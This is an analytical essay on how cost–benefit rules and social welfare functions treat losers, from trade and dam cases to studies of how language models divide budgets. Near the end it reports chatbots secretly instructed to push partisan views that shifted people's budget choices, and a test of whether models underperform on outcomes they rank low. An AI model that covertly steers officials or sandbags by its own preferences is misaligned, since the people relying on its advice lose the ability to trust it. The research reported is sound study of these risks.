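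Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, tracked workers as well as places from 2000 to 2019 by linking employment records to census data. By 2019, the exposed places had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it, but the people who worked in manufacturing at the start had, on average, not recovered. They were more likely to have stopped working or taken lower-paid jobs, and less likely to have moved to another area. Autor and colleagues find that almost all of the new jobs went to young adults and to immigrants taking their first job in the country. Many of these jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics.

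The two sets of results are compatible. Exposed places had more jobs relative to their original population, but fewer people left them than left other places, so the share of residents in work still fell. An advisor that measured recovery by counting jobs in each town would have reported success in 2019, even though most of the people who had lost out were still worse off.

### Would another rule have rejected the trade?

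Economists use trade models to estimate whether the country as a whole gained, because comparing exposed places with less exposed ones misses the benefit of cheaper goods, which everyone shares. In the two leading models that Autor and colleagues review, the average gain to Americans is about 0.2 per cent of income. A separate study of shop prices by Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager implies a larger benefit, with prices about 1.25 per cent lower. The number of areas that lost overall depends heavily on which figure is right.

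| Assumed gain to every area | Commuting zones that lost overall | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

These shares are rough because the estimate of lost income they rest on is only marginally statistically significant. Even so, the incomes of commuting zones diverged about four times as much as one of the models predicted. Within the exposed areas, lower-paid workers lost a larger share of their earnings, while cheaper imports helped rich and poor in about the same proportion.

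To see how the rules would treat such losses, suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000. Trade raises 99 of their incomes by $225 a year and cuts the other by $12,500. The average gain is then about 0.2 per cent, in line with the models. The losing worker's income falls by a quarter, the same loss that Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 for long-serving Pennsylvania workers several years after mass layoffs.

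| Option | Sum of money | Utilitarian sum (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No new trade | $0 | 0 |
| Trade, no compensation | +$9,775 | +0.157 |
| Trade, displaced worker fully compensated | +$9,775 | +0.195 |

The utilitarian approves of the trade even if the displaced worker gets nothing. With the same average gain, the utilitarian would reject it only if about five workers in every hundred lost a quarter of their income. A prioritarian with γ = 1 or 2 would also approve, if well-being is zero at $1,000 a year. Only someone applying leximin would object. Equity weights based on starting incomes wouldn't help the displaced worker, because everyone starts on $50,000 and so has the same weight.

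The rules do differ over compensation. Compensating the worker leaves the unweighted sum unchanged, or lowers it if payment has an administrative cost. The utilitarian prefers full compensation as long as delivering each dollar costs no more than about $1.15, and would pay up to about $1.34 per dollar to deliver the first few. On these figures, the unweighted total was at fault because it gave nobody a reason to pay the losers. It would be hard to argue that a better rule would have kept China out of the WTO.

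That is even clearer if the rule includes people outside the United States. The U.S. International Trade Commission expected the tariff cuts to raise China's GDP by 4.1 per cent and its households' welfare by 2.1 per cent. Average income in China was then $860 a year. At η = 1.3, an extra dollar at that income is worth about 100 times as much as one to an American on $30,000. A utilitarian who counted everyone equally would have given these gains enormous weight, whereas American appraisal concentrates on American residents. Somebody therefore has to tell an advisor whose well-being to count before it can apply any SWF to trade.

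### Assistance that reached few of the losers

The United States had promised to compensate workers who lost from trade. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) begins its history of that promise with Kaldor's 1939 argument that the winners from lower tariffs could pay the losers. President Kennedy turned the idea into policy, saying that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered displaced workers up to 75 per cent of their former pay for a year, as well as retraining and help with moving.

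In the first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications. Congress had tightened the conditions during negotiations, and the body that judged the applications interpreted those conditions even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the following two years. The programme expanded again in 2009, after much of the damage from Chinese competition had already happened. In 2010, officials certified about 280,000 workers, the most in any year since 1980.

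TAA benefits were small compared with the losses. *The China Syndrome* found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised TAA payments in an area by about 23 cents per resident and disability insurance payments by more than $8. For many people, disability insurance replaced more lost wages than the programme Congress had designed for the purpose. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) puts the average benefits at about $13,000 in training and $23,000 in income support. Together these would replace less than three years of the $12,500 annual loss in the example.

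Evidence on whether the programme helped those it reached is mixed. An official evaluation in 2012 matched participants with similar workers who claimed only unemployment insurance, and found that participants went on to earn less. But workers with worse prospects may have been more likely to sign up, and matching may not fully correct for this. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman avoids this problem by comparing cases assigned more or less at random to investigators, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Workers whose cases succeeded because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers whose cases failed, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's design is stronger, and his results suggest that TAA's main failing was that it reached too few workers. Autor and colleagues call the programme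 "far too small" to have helped most of the workers who lost jobs to imports.

TAA has taken no new workers since July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress still funds benefits for people who were already receiving them. By March 2025, the U.S. Department of Labor had petitions covering 192,296 workers that it had no power to investigate. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would revive the programme and let a single worker file a petition on behalf of a group.

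Most of this was political choice, and no rule for adding up gains and losses can make Congress keep a promise. Leibenluft traces much of the programme's instability to politicians offering it when they needed votes for a trade deal and neglecting it afterwards. Requiring actual compensation would have changed that bargain, because the trade deal's approval would have depended on the payments, whereas under the Kaldor–Hicks test it depended only on whether the winners could afford them.

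### Dams and the people who lived there

People displaced by a large dam can lose their homes and livelihoods at the same time. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body that the World Bank and the World Conservation Union helped set up, estimated in *Dams and Development* (2000) that large dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. The range is wide because many governments never properly counted the people displaced.

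Appraisals typically compared the value of electricity and irrigated crops with the cost of construction, plus an allowance for land and resettlement. The commission found that planners often left out people who farmed by custom without legal title, and people downstream who depended on fishing or seasonal floods. People whom officials did not list as affected received no compensation. Many of those who were listed received cash or poor land, and rarely regained their former standard of living.

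Dams in the commission's sample also cost 56 per cent more than planned on average, and those for irrigation tended to deliver less water than promised. Some would therefore have failed an unweighted test carried out honestly. An analyst who omits thousands of losers from an appraisal has misapplied the Kaldor–Hicks test, and critics can't fairly blame the test for that.

But counting everyone might not have been enough. Suppose a family permanently loses its whole income of $300 a year. If an analyst measures the damage by lost income and discounts it at 10 per cent, the family's loss is valued at $3,000. The total for twenty thousand such families is $60 million, which would hardly affect the assessment of a dam that costs billions. The loss looks small because the families are poor, and better forecasting would not correct that.

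The best-documented dispute concerns the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river in western India. In 1979 an Indian tribunal ruled that families who lost more than a quarter of their land should receive at least two hectares of irrigable land, a generous promise by the standards of the time. In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend $450 million for the dam. After years of protest, it commissioned an independent review from Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, and the Canadian judge Thomas Berger.

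Morse and Berger's 1992 report found that the reservoir would flood the land of at least 100,000 people in 245 villages, many from tribal communities. The canals were likely to affect as many as 140,000 farmers, whom the resettlement plans did not cover. The bank had approved the loan without knowing how many people would have to move. Two of the three states involved treated families who farmed forest land without a title as encroachers and did not offer them the two hectares. Morse and Berger concluded that proper resettlement was impossible under the prevailing circumstances and advised the bank to step back. In March 1993 India gave up the rest of the loan and continued the project with its own money. The prime minister inaugurated the finished dam in 2017.

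Sardar Sarovar brings water to a dry part of Gujarat, and its supporters can reasonably cite the millions of people who use it. The review mostly criticised missing information and broken commitments. It is therefore less relevant to the choice between a weighted and an unweighted sum than to the problem of approving a project before anyone has found out who will lose.

Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande provide cleaner evidence on the rule itself in *Dams* (2007), because they measured the effects of dams across India. Governments don't place dams at random, so comparing districts with and without them could mislead. Duflo and Pande used the slope of rivers instead. A gently sloping river suits an irrigation dam better than a flat one, so when a state built more dams, districts with suitable rivers tended to get more of them for reasons unrelated to their poverty.

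In districts downstream of a dam, farm output rose, harvests depended less on the rain and poverty fell. In the district where the dam stood, output hardly changed and poverty rose. Duflo and Pande estimated that the dams were marginally cost-effective overall but increased poverty in the country as a whole. An unweighted sum of costs and benefits would narrowly have approved the dams, but even modest equity weights could have reversed that result if the losers were poorer than the winners. The poverty figures are only a rough guide to whether they were, because a count of poor people ignores how much each person's income changed. Payments from downstream farmers to people near the dams could also have solved the problem, but Duflo and Pande's results suggest that such payments were inadequate or never made.

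### Analyses that leave out who gains and who loses

Officials who want to correct for an unweighted total of costs and benefits need to know who receives the benefits and who bears the costs. American agencies seldom tell them. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) lists distributional analysis among the official requirements that agencies often ignore, citing a 2016 survey she published with James Hammitt and Richard Zeckhauser. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn later examined 189 regulatory analyses and found that the analyses typically did not show how a rule would affect any particular group.

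*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) connects this gap to counting every dollar equally. Finding out who ends up with the gains and losses takes considerable work, as with the rent increases along the bus route. Cordes suggests borrowing methods from the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office, which already estimate who ultimately pays each tax.

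But the rule cannot be the whole explanation, because agencies also neglect the unweighted total. Robinson notes that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some do not quantify the benefits. She doesn't know how much of this comes from shortages of data, time or training, and how much from officials' fear of undermining a policy the administration wants. More than 40 years after presidents began requiring these analyses, many universities still teach the subject in only a few classes.

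Viscusi and Romer wanted a table of gains and losses by group, and Cordes recommends one too. Such a table would address most of the complaints in this literature. The surveys are evidence that agencies report only the total when nobody insists on more, but they don't directly support one social welfare function over another.

### Benefit–cost ratios and the British regions

British appraisal has a similar problem, but the losers are places that never received an investment. Officials often summarise a project by its benefit–cost ratio (BCR), the value of its benefits divided by its costs. For years, regional leaders argued that the Green Book's methods held back investment outside London and the south-east. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) reports this complaint and accepts that decision makers were still putting too much emphasis on BCRs. It does not estimate how much money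 any region missed out on, so the harm to poorer regions is plausible but unmeasured.

Such a bias could arise because the same percentage pay rise is worth more pounds where people earn more. Suppose two rail schemes each cost £700,000 a year, and each raises the pay of 1,000 commuters by 2 per cent. In a city where they earn £45,000, the benefit is £900,000 and the benefit–cost ratio is about 1.3. In a town where they earn £30,000, the benefit is £600,000 and the ratio is about 0.9. A utilitarian with η = 1 would value the two schemes equally, because both raise incomes by the same proportion. British transport analysts remove part of the effect by using national average values for time saved on commuting and leisure trips, but wages and land values still differ between regions.

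Some of the trouble came from officials misusing the benefit–cost ratio (BCR). Those who reject every project with a BCR below 2 depart from the Kaldor–Hicks test, which any project with a BCR above 1 passes. The ratio also doesn't measure a project's size. A scheme that costs £1 million and brings £3 million in benefits has a higher BCR than one that costs £100 million and brings £200 million, but the second has 50 times the net benefit.

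The Treasury rewrote the guidance in February 2026. Analysts may no longer reject a proposal only because its benefit–cost ratio falls below some threshold, and even a ratio below 1 can be value for money if the project has large benefits that nobody can express in pounds. They should use the ratios to compare ways of meeting the same objective, not to rank a railway against a hospital. The Treasury is also testing "place-based business cases" in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth, where officials appraise housing, transport and training as one package. An independent review has recommended lowering the main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent, which would help projects whose benefits take longer to arrive, but the Treasury has not yet responded.

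These changes give ministers more freedom to favour poorer places but do not require them to. The government has already directed £15.6 billion to transport in city regions. But a later government could use the same freedom to reward marginal constituencies, and this would be harder to detect than if it had to publish a weighted total. The Treasury has begun to publish the business cases for major projects, which should make such favouritism easier to detect if they show who benefits.

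### When the unweighted total helped

The best-known success of unweighted analysis protected people with very little political power. Lead in petrol damages children's brains, and American surveys in the late 1970s found that poor and black children had the most lead in their blood. Early in the Reagan administration, officials considered relaxing the limits on lead to help refiners. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then did a full cost–benefit analysis, which it published in 1985 as *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*.

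The EPA proposed to cut the limit on lead in gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986. It estimated that this would cost refiners about $608 million that year and bring benefits of $7.8 billion, mostly from lower blood pressure in adults. Because the link between lead and blood pressure was new and uncertain, the EPA also left it out of the calculation and still found a net gain of $1.3 billion. The analysis persuaded an administration that was otherwise trying to reduce regulation.

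The EPA valued the benefit to children at $600 million, which covered only medical treatment and extra teaching. It put no price on the lifelong loss of intelligence and gave poor children no extra weight, but the rule still passed. When a policy does great harm and costs little to change, changing it will score better under almost any SWF. The unweighted total has the advantage that a hostile official can't dismiss it as somebody's view of fairness.

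Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey (2005) argue in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* that a cost–benefit test would probably have stopped the United States from starting to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, when nobody could yet measure the benefits well. Without those first steps, they argue, some of the evidence that later made the case so strong would have been missing. This is a fair warning about missing data, but it applies equally to utilitarian and prioritarian analysis, since neither can count a harm that nobody has measured.

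Cost–benefit analysis has also exposed wasteful schemes that politicians liked. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, took land from more than 300 families for the Tellico dam. The discovery of a rare fish, the snail darter, halted the work, and Congress set up a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the law on endangered species. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused an exemption. The dam was almost complete, but the officials found that just finishing it would cost about $7.2 million a year, against benefits of $6.5 million.

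Congress overruled them within months by adding a clause to a spending bill, and the valley flooded that November. The families who had lost their farms would have been better off if the government had followed the unweighted total. Projects like Tellico usually have a few determined backers, while the cost is spread across millions of taxpayers. The unweighted total includes all of those small losses, which elected representatives often fail to count in full.

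### Learning about rules from cases

A handful of famous cases cannot show how often an unweighted total leads governments to bad decisions, or whether a weighted one would do so less often. Writers remember the China shock and Sardar Sarovar because they went badly, while defenders of cost–benefit analysis remember the phase-out of leaded petrol because it went well. Nobody has randomly assigned social welfare functions to governments, and the American experiment with equity weights was too short to provide a comparison.

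In several of the cases, a different welfare function would have achieved little without more data. A prioritarian advisor in 1999 could not have given extra weight to displaced furniture workers when the forecast contained only their industry's output. But the choice of function and the missing data are connected, because an agency that uses the unweighted sum has no need to collect that data.

The record is more useful for judging how likely compensation is. The transport ministry in the previous section needed at least a 41 per cent chance of a tax change before the port became the better choice. Advocates of the unweighted total often treat compensation as someone else's responsibility and don't state its probability. TAA was a law with its own budget, but it failed to reach most of the people it was meant to help. The families on the Narmada had a tribunal's ruling in their favour, which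 is a much firmer commitment than the household beside the lorry route is likely to get.

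## How language models distribute resources when asked

Before anyone asked a chatbot to divide a budget, researchers built AI systems that distributed resources according to an objective they specified. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulated a small economy whose members gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. While the members learned how to earn a living, a second system, the planner, learned what tax rate to set for each income bracket. The planner was trained to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, meaning total income. Equality falls as the Gini coefficient rises. This coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

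If equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the objective is a rank-weighted rule applied to income instead of well-being. For the three households it works out as

(5 × poorest income + 3 × middle income + richest income) / 3.

The port raises this figure by £500 and the buses by about £1,430, so the planner would rank the buses first, the port second and doing nothing last.

In the simulation, the planner's taxes scored 16 per cent better on the trade-off between equality and productivity than the Saez formula, an established method for calculating tax rates from estimates of how people respond to them. The planner set a higher top rate and paid larger subsidies to low earners. When people played the game for money, the planner's taxes did only about as well as Saez's on this trade-off, though they scored better on a measure that gives poorer players more weight. In a later version, *The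 AI Economist* (2021), researchers also trained a planner on a utilitarian objective. It beat the Saez tax by more than 8 per cent with four simulated workers, but by only about 2 per cent with ten. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up, calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies for real use. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the planner and also reports better results than Saez's taxes in a simulation.

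Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried a different objective in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They trained a system to design a rule that people would vote for. Four players received coins, often in unequal amounts, and chose how many to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60 per cent. The rule decided how to share out the fund. The learned rule won 66 per cent of votes against equal division, 61 per cent against paying players in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5 per cent against its closest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. The learned rule worked much like this rival, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

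A rule that wins the most votes may not maximise welfare, because votes don't measure how much each player gains or loses. A rule could win three votes out of four by taking everything from the fourth player. In this game that strategy would have backfired. Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, and it paid mostly the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. The household beside the lorry route lacks this power, because withdrawing its support wouldn't make the port less profitable.

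### Sharing out work among twelve recipients

Language models usually receive no formula for distributing resources. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models play the mayor of a small town who assigns tasks, one at a time, to 12 members, which were smaller language models of very different ability. Each assignment earned its recipient a commission, whether or not the recipient solved the task. Shi and colleagues told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and reported the Gini coefficient after every round, but did not say how much efficiency to give up for fairness.

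Shi and colleagues then scored each model with the formula

score = (1 − Gini) × ROI.

The Gini coefficient here measures inequality in the number of tasks each member received. Return on investment (ROI) is the reward from solved tasks divided by the cost of the computing members used. The table compares the best and worst models with three simple strategies.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | ROI | Score |
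|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness heuristic | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Efficiency heuristic | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

(The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, presumably because all three are averages over 63 sets of tasks.)

Two heuristics beat all 20 models. The fairness heuristic gives each task to the member who has had the fewest so far, and breaks ties in favour of the most productive member. The efficiency heuristic chooses among the members with the highest returns to date. Choosing at random beat 15 of the models.

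Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation, because they gave much more work to some members than to others. But a utilitarian adds up well-being, and in this town members gain only the commission from a task. Suppose there are 60 commissions to hand out and each member's well-being is the logarithm of the number they receive. Giving all 12 members five each produces a total of 12 × ln 5, or about 19.3. Giving 11 each to the four ablest members and two each to the other eight produces only about 15.1. A utilitarian who cared about the members would therefore distribute commissions much as the fairness heuristic does. A utilitarian would also count any benefit of solved tasks to other people in the town, but the benchmark includes no such people. Favouring productive recipients maximises output, which is closer to unweighted cost–benefit analysis than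 to the utilitarian sum.

It is also doubtful that the models were maximising output. GPT-5 produced the most unequal distribution, yet its return was little more than a third of the efficiency heuristic's. One reason may be that every mayor began with a table of the members' scores on standard tests. GPT-5's assignments followed those scores closely (a correlation of 0.80), while DeepSeek-V3's followed them less closely (0.56) and depended more on results. So some of the inequality probably came from relying too much on these scores. An official who saw only the final distribution could easily mistake this factual error for a view about fairness.

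### A social budget for Spain and Germany

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gave four models a task much closer to government. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each divided the whole social budgets of Spain and Germany six times each, for 48 allocations in total. They split each budget among 72 lines in 12 areas of spending. The prompt gave the size of the budget and described the country's main problems, such as youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of refugees in Germany.

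The models gave pensions and other spending on older people 15.3 per cent of the budget in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany, compared with a real share of 40 to 45 per cent. The last column below shows what each area would receive if a model divided the money equally among the 72 lines.

| Area | Real share (approximate) | Models' average | Equal split over 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 6.9% |
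| Health | 27.5% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Family and children | 9% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 5.5% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 2% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán call the gap a systematic bias. They suggest that the models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, rather than what governments spend money on. That is plausible, but the layout of the form could explain part of the gap. The models' shares for housing and employment were close to an equal split across the lines, and GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 per cent, close to one-twelfth. A form with 20 lines for pensions and two for housing might have produced a very different budget. The comparison also exaggerates the gap. The real shares that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán list already add up to between 85 and 102 per cent without education, justice or the environment, which the models' budgets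 also had to cover.

Even without these problems, a recommendation that departs from current spending would not necessarily be wrong. An advisor that always reproduced the current budget would be useless. Existing budgets, like tax schedules, reflect lobbying and old compromises as well as considered judgement, and Spain may well need to spend more on housing.

But these budgets would be indefensible as advice for next year. Cutting pensions from 42.5 to 15.3 per cent of Spain's $390 billion would take about $106 billion a year from people who have mostly stopped working and planned their lives around the money. With the same number of pensioners, the average pension would fall by 64 per cent. At η = 1, offsetting that loss for a pensioner with no other income would require almost tripling the income of someone who started with the same amount. A utilitarian would object as strongly as anyone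 who thinks governments should keep their promises. A fairer test would ask each model where to spend an extra billion, or which billion to cut, because ministers rarely set a budget from scratch.

The averages also hide large differences between models and between runs. Claude Sonnet 4 gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent and hardly varied between runs, whereas DeepSeek-V3's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 per cent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced almost the same budget for both countries, although the prompt described different problems for each. An official who asked one model once would learn little about what another model, or the same model on another run, would recommend.

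### Equal shares in medicine

The mayors spread work unequally, but the models in a medical study seem to have leaned towards equality. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case ended in a choice between two defensible actions that served different values: the patient's wishes, the patient's health, avoiding harm, or justice in the use of scarce resources. When justice was one of the two, the models chose it between 57 and 70 per cent of the time. Most of those choices favoured distributing resources equally, and fewer gave priority to the patients in greatest need.

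Both studies tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a difference in models doesn't explain their different results. The more likely reason is that equality affected the total benefit differently in each. In the town, an equal distribution meant giving work to members who often failed, which lowered output. In the medical cases, Zhao and colleagues' category of equality includes whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses up a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Refusing such a therapy leaves more money for other patients, which may increase the total benefit.

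Suppose $2 million could give either ten more years of life to a five-year-old with a rare disease or one more year to each of 40 people aged 60. If every year adds one unit to lifetime well-being, a utilitarian helps the 40 people, since 40 is more than 10. Someone who wants patients to get similar shares of the budget would also refuse the child's treatment. A prioritarian with γ = 1 would pay for it, because ln(15/5) is about 1.10, while 40 × ln(61/60) is only about 0.66. A model that turned the child down could therefore be following either the utilitarian sum or a rule of equal shares. So a utilitarian can favour the choice that Zhao and colleagues call equality, and would often reject the one that Shi and colleagues call utilitarian.

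Zhao and colleagues are right that a preference for equal shares could neglect the sickest patients, but their evidence that the models' choices are mistaken is weaker. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them, but no doctors or patients answered the same questions. The models replied with a single letter and gave no reasons.

### Who deserves help

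Newer models apply a principle found in none of the SWFs in the earlier sections. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, which suggested their race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time, as anonymity requires. When the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, equal splits became much rarer, and the average gap between white applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

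The reason for a person's hardship mattered far more. Applicants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as being laid off after months of weak sales, received $469 more on average than those who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting in the hope of finding better work. Those who had caused their own trouble received $691 more than applicants whose trouble had a stigmatised cause, such as heavy drinking. Within this last group, people who had begun to put things right received $795 more than those who had not.

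An SWF depends only on how well off people are, so two tenants who face the same eviction and would gain equally from the money have equal claims, whoever is to blame. A utilitarian could defend some of these gaps by arguing that the money would do less good for some applicants than for others. That might justify giving more to somebody in treatment for alcoholism than to somebody still drinking, but it is harder to see how it could justify giving less to the tenant who quit than to the one who lost a job. Surveys show that people in Western countries make similar distinctions when they judge welfare claimants, but Lukk warns against treating this as a reason for models to make them too. A government might decide that responsibility should count, but it should not adopt that principle by accident through its choice of software.

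### How much depends on the prompt

Small changes in wording can alter the distribution. When Shi and colleagues warned the mayors that they must be fair or risk dismissal, the equality score (1 − Gini) rose by 0.08 on average, while the return fell. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose much more, from 0.48 to 0.70. The warning combined a threat with an instruction to be fair, so the threat may not have caused the change. Either way, a ministry that added such a sentence to its instructions would change the advisor's social welfare function, probably without describing it that way.

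When Shi and colleagues limited explanations to one sentence, eight of the nine models they tested distributed work more unequally. They interpret this as models becoming more utilitarian when they think less. However, only five of the nine earned a higher return, so at least three became more unequal without earning more.

In the medical study, Zhao and colleagues found that the odds of three GPT models choosing the option that respected the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. A model that chose this option half the time for a committee would choose it about 85 per cent of the time for an individual. But the study compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case, and committees tend to face different problems from individuals. Some of the difference may therefore be a reasonable response to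 the facts of each case.

### Newer models

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked several models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in any of these tests, to judge their own share instead of dividing things among others. In a typical question, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the model, as one of the pirates, says whether its share is acceptable or whether it would rather swap. Hosseini and other researchers had put the same questions to 150 people in an earlier study. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as its human counterpart 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model.

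The models were much more likely to approve of an envy-free division, in which no pirate would prefer another's share, than of one that came close to this standard. The difference mattered less to people. The models were also more selfish than people. They almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while some people did. The form of the question mattered here as well. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three older models and found that they compared a share with a fair portion of the whole when asked whether it was acceptable, but looked at their own gain when offered a swap. These results concern a recipient's view of a division, so they are only indirect evidence about how the same model would advise a government.

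Most of the other results are about models that companies have since replaced. The tests involving mayors and medical cases used nothing newer than GPT-5 and its contemporaries, and those involving Spanish and German budgets included GPT-4o, from 2024. Lukk's models are more recent, but none of these studies covers models released in the autumn of 2026. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a government would get from an AI advisor now. GPT-5.6-Terra's result also gives no reason to assume that more capable models will share people's sense of fairness.

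### Stated preferences and actual behaviour

If a model's answers are consistent, researchers can work out a ranking of outcomes from them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They fitted a utility to each outcome, and these utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Earlier work with this method found that some models valued people of certain nationalities above others. A government would want to know if its advisor did this, because a social welfare function with that feature would violate anonymity.

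Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcomes they would fund. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the models were urged to do well, their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the panel could recognise extra effort.

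This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that an advisor would put less effort into policies it ranks low. But an advisor could work equally carefully on every option and still recommend the one it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations did follow their stated preferences, which is more relevant to a policy advisor.

An auditor could use the same kind of repeated choice to estimate how a model weighs rich people's gains against poor people's losses. The auditor would offer it many versions of the port, each taking £500 from the household on £15,000 and giving a different amount to the household on £90,000. If the model begins to approve at a gain of G pounds, its advice implies

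η ≈ ln(G / 500) / ln 6,

where 6 is the ratio of the two incomes. A model that switches at £3,000 has an implied η of 1, and one that follows the Green Book's 1.3 would switch at about £5,100. The estimate would combine the falling value of money with any extra priority for the worse off, but a minister could compare it directly with official guidance. Repeating the test with different wording would show whether the model has a stable rate at all. None of these studies has done this, and their scores and labels are a poor substitute for it.

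### What a biased model does to the person using it

An experiment suggests that a model whose advice leans one way might sway officials, even though they make the final decision and could correct for the bias. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to favour liberal positions and others to favour conservative ones, and left the rest neutral.

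The table shows how participants' allocations changed, in percentage points of the budget, when they talked to a chatbot with the opposite political leaning.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

After a short conversation, the Democrats moved $5.7 million of a $100 million budget out of education. Not every change in the table differs clearly from what happened with the neutral chatbot, but both groups' changes in education do, as do the Democrats' shift towards veterans and the Republicans' shift away from public safety.

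The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and Fisher and colleagues made them much more partisan than an ordinary model. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the city, and nobody checked whether their views lasted. An experienced budget official might be harder to persuade. But a newer model could be more persuasive, and about half of the participants asked the chatbot what it thought of their allocation, which is how an official would use an advisor.

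The US Department of Transportation relies on a qualified employee to review what its AI systems produce. In this experiment, participants who recognised that their chatbot was biased shifted their allocations about as much as those who did not. Those who said they knew more about AI shifted theirs slightly less.

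## Who chooses the rule, and what the advisor should report

A ministry that buys an AI advisor also gets a rule for weighing one household's gain against another's loss, even if nobody chose that rule. There are four main ways to make the choice deliberately. Elected authorities could set the rule and leave the advisor to apply it. The advisor could learn the rule from past decisions or from what the public thinks is fair. Its designers could build in the rule they think has the best arguments. Or the advisor could optimise no single rule and report how the policy options fare under several.

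### Rules set by elected authorities

People who know all the arguments still disagree about how much priority the worse off should have, and a government can't wait for them to agree. Somebody with the authority to decide can choose the rule instead. Adler gives an elected president and a legislature as examples. Voters can remove them, and if the rule is published, opponents can say exactly what they would change. Gabriel, in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Rawls to argue that AI systems that help shape a society's basic structure must meet a standard of public justification. A rule that a legislature has debated is more likely to meet that standard than one that a model learned in training.

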